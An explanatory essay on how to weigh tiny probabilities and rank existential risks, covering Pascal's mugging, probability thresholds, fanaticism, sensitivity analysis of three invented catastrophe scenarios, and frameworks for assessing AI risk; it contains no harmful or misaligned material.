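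Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out the best-known example, Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Suppose the listener gives this a one in a trillion chance of being true:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹² = 1 million days

Handing over a few dollars would have an expected value of more than 2,700 years of happiness. If the listener thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Almost everyone agrees that handing over the money would be foolish, but it is hard to say exactly where the reasoning fails.

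EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes one reply, which is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If there is only about a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people, the expected number affected is always one, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. The listener can then multiply by the small chance that someone with such powers would be telling the truth. This reply works against muggers who make up their numbers, but it doesn't help when the small probability is well supported.

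Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives a version of Pascal's mugging without a mugger. A donor can either save a thousand lives for certain by preventing malaria or fund research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times that of the malaria charity, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

A common defence of expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, because good and bad luck average out. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles people will face. Someone who took a million independent gambles, each with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success, would have only a one in a trillion chance of ever winning. Another defence derives expected value from principles of consistent choice, but the standard versions imply a limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and Barrett's example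 works only if the value keeps growing.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, they will needlessly end up poor and close to death in situations like Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game.

The threshold could be almost anywhere. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next day, although mortality tables gave him roughly that chance. Two other proposals appear in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen. They would have very different effects on Ord's list:

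| Threshold | Proposed by | Risks on Ord's list that would count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, stellar explosions |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | Asteroids and comets, stellar explosions |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | None |

Buffon's reason is weak because people can be wrong to ignore a risk. His figure was also for a single day, and the same daily risk adds up to about 3.5% over a year. A man who ignores it when planning his afternoon should still consider it when deciding whether to write a will.

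### One risk split into a hundred

Every threshold of this kind depends on the chosen unit of time, as Buffon's did on the day. According to the EA Forum, a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of less than one in 5 billion per minute. A threshold between those figures would include the risk if it were stated per century and exclude it if it were stated per minute.

Splitting a scenario into routes has the same effect. Suppose engineered pandemics have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, spread equally over 100 laboratories that might each release the pathogen, and a rival scenario has a single cause and a probability of 0.02%. The threshold is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%:

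One scenario: 0.5%, above the threshold  
A hundred routes: 0.005% each, all below the threshold

An assessor who applies the threshold to each laboratory separately ignores the pandemics and ranks the rival scenario first, although the pandemics are 25 times as likely.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that there may be no obviously correct way to group outcomes. Two military commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3%. A stray missile from the first test would hit a building with 100 people inside. One from the second test would hit either a building with 99 people inside or one with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Under their rule, the first commander has to take the danger into account and the second can ignore it, even though the two tests are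 equally dangerous in every way that seems to matter.

One fix is to group equally bad outcomes before applying the threshold. This works for the 100 laboratories if each release would do the same harm, but not for the second commander, because 99 deaths and 101 deaths are not equally bad. It also fails for extinction at different times. Kosonen observes that a catastrophe between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 has a tiny probability, and that every extra hour of human life might add a little value, so extinctions an hour apart may not be equally bad.

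Lowering the threshold when there are more outcomes also has the odd result that offering a free prize can make an acceptable test unacceptable. Barrington imagines a third commander whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, so he may ignore the danger. Someone then offers him one of many different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome is now very unlikely by itself, so the threshold has to be lowered or every outcome would be ignored. With the lower threshold, he can no longer ignore the danger.

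Pruss (2022) gives a simpler example in *How to discount small probabilities* of a choice in which every outcome's probability falls below the threshold. A machine picks a whole number at random and pays that many dollars. If the numbers run from −1 to 998, each has a probability of 0.1%, and the average prize is $498.50. Someone who ignored every outcome below a 0.5% threshold would have no reason to play.

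A more careful version avoids most of these problems by ignoring only the extremes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call it tail discounting in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The assessor ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end except to break ties. An outcome at the bad end counts if the probability of that outcome *or anything worse* is above the threshold, so dividing a catastrophe into a hundred routes makes no difference.

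Suppose the threshold is again 0.01%, extinction has a probability of 0.005%, and dystopias worse than extinction have a probability of 0.02%. Extinction or worse then has a probability of 0.025%, which is above the threshold, so extinction counts. If the dystopias had a probability of only 0.001%, the total would be 0.006% and both would be ignored. Whether to worry about extinction would therefore depend on the probability of something even worse. This is strange, but much less strange than making it depend on the number of laboratories.

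### What a threshold costs

Every threshold also makes people ignore differences between risks that fall below it. In another of Barrington's cases, a doctor who ignores risks under 1 in 500,000 can choose between a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 in 1 million chance. The doctor should choose the safer vaccine, but under a strict threshold the two are equally good.

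Tiny differences in probability then matter enormously if they cross the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that under tail discounting, saving one life with a probability slightly above the threshold can never be worse than creating any number of good lives with a probability slightly below it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a per cent. They also doubt that a threshold removes the original problem. If the threshold is 0.001%, people may still have to give up a certain, very good outcome for a 0.0011% chance of a vastly better one.

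The main argument in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" is about a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 693 of them the ticket is more likely to fail than to work, and after 50,000 its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹.

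Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do one of three unattractive things:

- refuse some trade of this kind, however much larger the new prize is
- give up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C

We can refuse to trade a higher probability for a larger prize by ignoring probabilities below a threshold, or by putting an upper limit on value, so that a prize lasting ten times as long might be hardly any better. Both methods make choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. For example, if value has a limit and distant galaxies are already full of happy people, helping people on Earth might add almost nothing to the total.

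Wilkinson (2020, *In defence of fanaticism*) concludes from similar problems that people should accept the long shots. He argues that avoiding them would make today's choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, and often on tiny differences in probability. He finds it quite believable, by comparison, that people should prefer the tiny chance.

Beckstead and Thomas are more doubtful, because accepting long shots has its own problems. It makes the St. Petersburg game better than any of its possible prizes, and it makes any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, better than any certain finite benefit. Chappell's argument for including high-stakes possibilities had the same problem when one of them was infinite.

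### Large risks and small contributions

Few comparisons of existential risks depend on settling this dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging has little bearing on AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are far above every threshold in the table, so none of the thresholds changes that part of his ranking.

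The risk may be large, however, when the chance that one person or project will prevent it is tiny. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring existential risks on grounds of small probability, but thinks it fails when many people face the same choice. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 100,000 interceptors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it, independently of one another:

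One interceptor: 0.005%  
All of them: 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If each operator used Buffon's threshold to ignore their own contribution, nobody would launch and the asteroid would hit. The threshold is therefore the wrong rule here, and the operators have to consider what they can achieve together.

The reply works less well for a project when no one else is working towards the same result. Barrett's research would still have a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success however the donors grouped their money. To check whether a ranking depends on such small chances, an assessor can group the routes to each catastrophe, then calculate the ranking twice, once with every outcome and once without those less likely than, say, one in a billion. Leaving them out would not change the order of AI and engineered pandemics on Ord's list, but it would reduce the value of Barrett's research from a billion expected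 lives to none.

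## A comparison of three scenarios worked from start to finish

The three scenarios in this section and all their numbers are invented. Their probabilities run from about 0.3% to 2%, far above the thresholds below which Buffon and others proposed ignoring a probability. All three scenarios cover the same century and allow for the precautions people will probably take anyway. Losses are given as percentages of the future's value, with extinction counted as a 100% loss.

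In scenario A, a new technology escapes control. There is a 50% chance that someone builds it, a 20% chance that it then escapes, and a 10% chance that nobody regains control after that. The average loss is 80%.

In scenario B, someone releases an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone. The chance of a release is 40%. Quarantine, vaccines and sealed refuges could each still prevent extinction. Each has a 20% chance of failing once the pathogen is released, and if all three fail, humanity dies out.

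In scenario C, a tyranny takes over the world. One state has a 25% chance of gaining a decisive military lead, a 20% chance of using it to conquer everyone else, and a 40% chance of keeping power after its founders die. The average loss is 30%.

A: 50% × 20% × 10% = 1.0%; 1.0% × 80% = 0.80%  
B: 40% × 20% × 20% × 20% = 0.32%; 0.32% × 100% = 0.32%  
C: 25% × 20% × 40% = 2.0%; 2.0% × 30% = 0.60%

Ranked by expected loss, the starting order is A, C, B, although C is the most likely of the three. These figures leave out the chance that one of the other scenarios also happens, but including it would lower each figure by only about 1%.

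C's 30% loss is a weighted average of two outcomes. In a quarter of cases the regime never falls and destroys 90% of the future's value, and in the rest it eventually falls after destroying 10%. The comparison includes both outcomes, although only the first would count as an existential catastrophe.

### Changing one number at a time

The simplest way to test a ranking is to change one number, leave the others alone and recalculate. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed more than 100 articles on valuing investments and found that analysts rely far too heavily on this method. It is still a good place to start:

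| Change | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 0.32% | 0.60% | A, C, B |
| A's last step is 7% instead of 10% | 0.56% | 0.32% | 0.60% | C, A, B |
| B's trigger is 60% instead of 40% | 0.80% | 0.48% | 0.60% | A, C, B |
| A common cause defeats B's safeguards 5% of the time | 0.80% | 2.15% | 0.60% | B, A, C |
| C's loss is 50% instead of 30% | 0.80% | 0.32% | 1.00% | C, A, B |

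Any of the three scenarios can come first. The largest jump is in B, although each safeguard in the fourth row still fails 20% of the time. The common cause now accounts for five of those 20 percentage points. In the 95% of cases where it doesn't strike, each safeguard fails separately 15.8% of the time:

P(all three fail) = 5% + 95% × (15.8%)³ = 5.37%  
P(B) = 40% × 5.37% = 2.15%

This is the beta-factor calculation with a small refinement, since it counts separate failures only when the common cause has not already struck.

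### Finding where the order changes

The changes in that table were arbitrary, and a reader might reasonably ask why C's loss rose to 50% and not to 35%. It is more useful to find the value at which two scenarios change places. C draws level with A when its expected loss reaches 0.8%, and since its probability is 2%, that happens at a loss of 40%. The other inputs work the same way:

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the order changes |
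|---|---|---|
| A's last step | 10% | Below 7.5%, C passes A |
| A's loss | 80% | Below 60%, C passes A |
| C's last step | 40% | Above 53%, C passes A |
| C's loss | 30% | Above 40%, C passes A |
| B's trigger | 40% | Above 75%, B passes C |
| Failure rate of one of B's safeguards | 20% | Above 37.5%, B passes C; above 50%, B passes A |
| Common cause in B | 0% | Above about 0.8%, B passes C; above about 1.3%, B passes A |

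Each row gives people something specific to dispute. For example, C's loss reaches 40% if the chance that the regime never falls is 37.5% instead of 25%. Someone who has studied how dictatorships end may have a view on that chance, even if they have none on what share of the future's value a tyranny would destroy.

The ranking is most sensitive to the probability of a common cause. B takes first place if one weakness would defeat quarantine, vaccines and refuges together in just 14 of every 1,000 releases. For example, a single government might run all three and collapse in the first weeks of the pandemic. The values of beta that nuclear engineers found for reactor parts, 0.1 to 0.2, would put the probability of a common cause at 2% to 4% and B comfortably first. Reactor parts are a poor guide to pandemic defences, but it would be hard to argue that the true figure is below 1.3%.

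B's trigger has much less effect on which scenario comes first. If the safeguards are independent, B at most equals A, even when a release is certain. If the common cause is 5%, B stays first until the chance of a release drops below 15%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes the general point that an error in an input matters less when large changes in it barely affect the result. The assessor's time is therefore better spent looking for weaknesses that the safeguards share than refining the 40% estimate.

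### Changing several numbers together

Suppose that any input to A or C could be a fifth too high or too low. Changing one input could lower A to 0.64% or raise C to 0.72%, but neither change alone would reverse their order. If one of A's inputs is a fifth too high and one of C's is a fifth too low, C ranks first.

Changing one number at a time misses every case of this kind. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains why geometrically. With two inputs, the possible values form a square, and changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each side but never a corner. With more inputs, the square becomes a many-dimensional cube, and all the tested points lie on or inside a ball that just fits within it. For ten inputs, the ball fills only a quarter of 1% of the cube. The paper therefore accepts the method only for linear models, in which the effects of separate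 changes add up. A chain of probabilities does not qualify, because its terms are multiplied.

Scenarios A and C have eight inputs between them, including the losses. If each input can be a fifth below its starting value, equal to it, or a fifth above it, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. C ranks above A in 1,711 of them, or 26%.

A should still rank first. If the three values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average expected losses are still 0.80% and 0.60%. The 26% is the chance that learning the true values would reverse the order.

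If the probability of the common cause is equally likely to be 0%, 2.5% or 5%, and B's other inputs stay the same, B's expected loss is 0.32%, 1.23% or 2.15%, and the average is also 1.23%. On these figures B should rank first, even though it ranked last on the starting estimate.

B comes first in 64% of the 19,683 combinations. Sorting the combinations by result shows that B never comes first when the common cause is zero, and that these cases make up 93% of the combinations in which it does not come first. Kozlova and Yeomans describe this technique as Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst divides the results into two groups, such as "B first" and "B not first", and looks for inputs whose values differ sharply between them.

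With more inputs, or with a continuous range for each, nobody can check every combination. A Monte Carlo simulation instead takes thousands of random draws, as *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did with its survey answers. The analyst must still assume which inputs tend to be wrong together. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. They also say that the work of modelling correlations grows quickly, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs form 45. The three scenarios here have ten probabilities, not counting the losses.

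Correlated errors can make a ranking either more or less secure. If an assessor overstates every probability by a fifth, the results for A and C are too high by the same factor, because both have three steps, and A still exceeds C by a ratio of four to three. Treating those errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty about their order. For harder cases, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools for representing dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with conditional probabilities attached. A copula is a mathematical function that describes how uncertain quantities vary together.

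### The largest risk and the best project

Suppose the common cause is 5%, so that B has the largest expected loss. A natural next step would be to improve one of its safeguards. Cutting that safeguard's failure rate by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, achieves very little. Cutting the common cause by a fifth achieves ten times as much:

One safeguard fails 16% of the time: 2.15% to 2.11%, a fall of 0.04 points  
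Common cause falls from 5% to 4%: 2.15% to 1.75%, a fall of 0.40 points

The second line does not change each safeguard's separate failures. Even improving all three safeguards to 16% would lower B only to 2.06%.

Cutting the probability of any one step of A by a fifth would reduce A's expected loss by 0.16 points. If the projects cost the same, that is four times as good as improving one of B's safeguards, although B is the larger risk. It is less than half as good as reducing B's common cause. A funder who knew only that the risks ranked B, A, C could easily fund the safeguard improvement, which is the worst of these three projects.

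### A framework for assessing AI systems

Companies and regulators also have to make such comparisons, usually with much less agreement about the numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is one of the more detailed attempts to improve it. It takes the method nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate accident risk and adapts it to general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the work.

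Assessors start with a list of the system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. They take each item in turn, imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace the steps between the system and the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Each step gets a conditional probability where possible, as in this simplified case:

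P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

This is the same kind of chain as scenario A. Wisakanto and colleagues also tell assessors to consider how the steps depend on one another and how many opportunities for misuse will arise during the period.

For every scenario, the assessors keep a log of the steps, the main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how far the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. The entry for scenario B would have to include the assumption that the safeguards fail independently and the fact that a common cause of 1.3% would put B first. Readers could not learn either from the 0.32% alone.

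Team members make their first estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their assumptions and may revise their numbers, but they do not have to agree. The team then adopts the highest estimate that still seems well justified, to avoid understating the risk.

Using the highest estimate is sensible caution when deciding whether to release a system, but it can distort a ranking. Suppose three assessors all give one scenario 1%, and give another 0.1%, 0.1% and 2%. The second scenario has the lower average, about 0.7%, but ranks first because the team uses the 2%. Scenarios that assessors disagree about would tend to rank higher.

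### What the framework leaves unquantified

Wisakanto and colleagues give their final estimates as bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and there are six levels of severity. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

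With independent safeguards, Scenario B's probability of 0.32% gives it a risk level of 8. Adding the 5% common cause moves it up a band, to 9, so the framework would reflect the most important change in the example. But 9 is the top of the scale, and the highest severity level starts at 500 million deaths. A pandemic with a 2% chance of killing 500 million people would also get a 9, even if the survivors rebuilt and most of the future's value remained. The framework was built to assess AI systems, and comparing existential risks would require at least one more severity level.

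The summary also reports the highest risk level in each category instead of adding the scenarios up. Ten independent routes to extinction with a 0.5% chance each would all get an 8, and so would the category, but their combined probability is 4.9%, which belongs in the band above. A second table counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice the problem by adding them up.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. The framework has no error bars and no way yet to model several AI systems failing for the same reason. The estimates depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and two teams might reach different results. No list of scenarios can include dangers that nobody has thought of.

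Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to address that last problem. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. The US government already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Keeping the two groups apart seems wise, since a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, especially to whoever wrote it. The process would reduce the number of unimagined dangers but could never show that none remained, so any ranking of A, B and C covers only those three.

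### What a published comparison should state

*The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, asks officials to give a central estimate and a range, and to explain the assumptions behind both. It also warns that the usual ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes such as a pandemic. Every scenario in a comparison of existential risks is such an outcome. The default central estimate is the most likely value, which would be zero for every scenario here. The comparison should therefore use expected values, which the Green Book allows.

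Some details may be too dangerous to publish, such as how an attacker could defeat a particular safeguard. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured giving those details only to trusted technical bodies and sharing the broader findings more widely. Most of what a reader needs in order to check a ranking is harmless:

- the outcome, the period, the scale on which losses are measured and any threshold for counting a catastrophe as existential
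- the probability of every step, what it is conditional on, and the loss for each outcome, all before rounding
- who made each estimate, when, on what evidence, and whether the published figure is a mean, a median or the highest of several
- which steps, safeguards and scenarios the authors treated as independent, why, and the size of any common cause they assumed
- the values at which the order changes, and whether it survives when several inputs change together
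- the routes and scenarios the authors left out, and whether each total is therefore likely to be too low or too high
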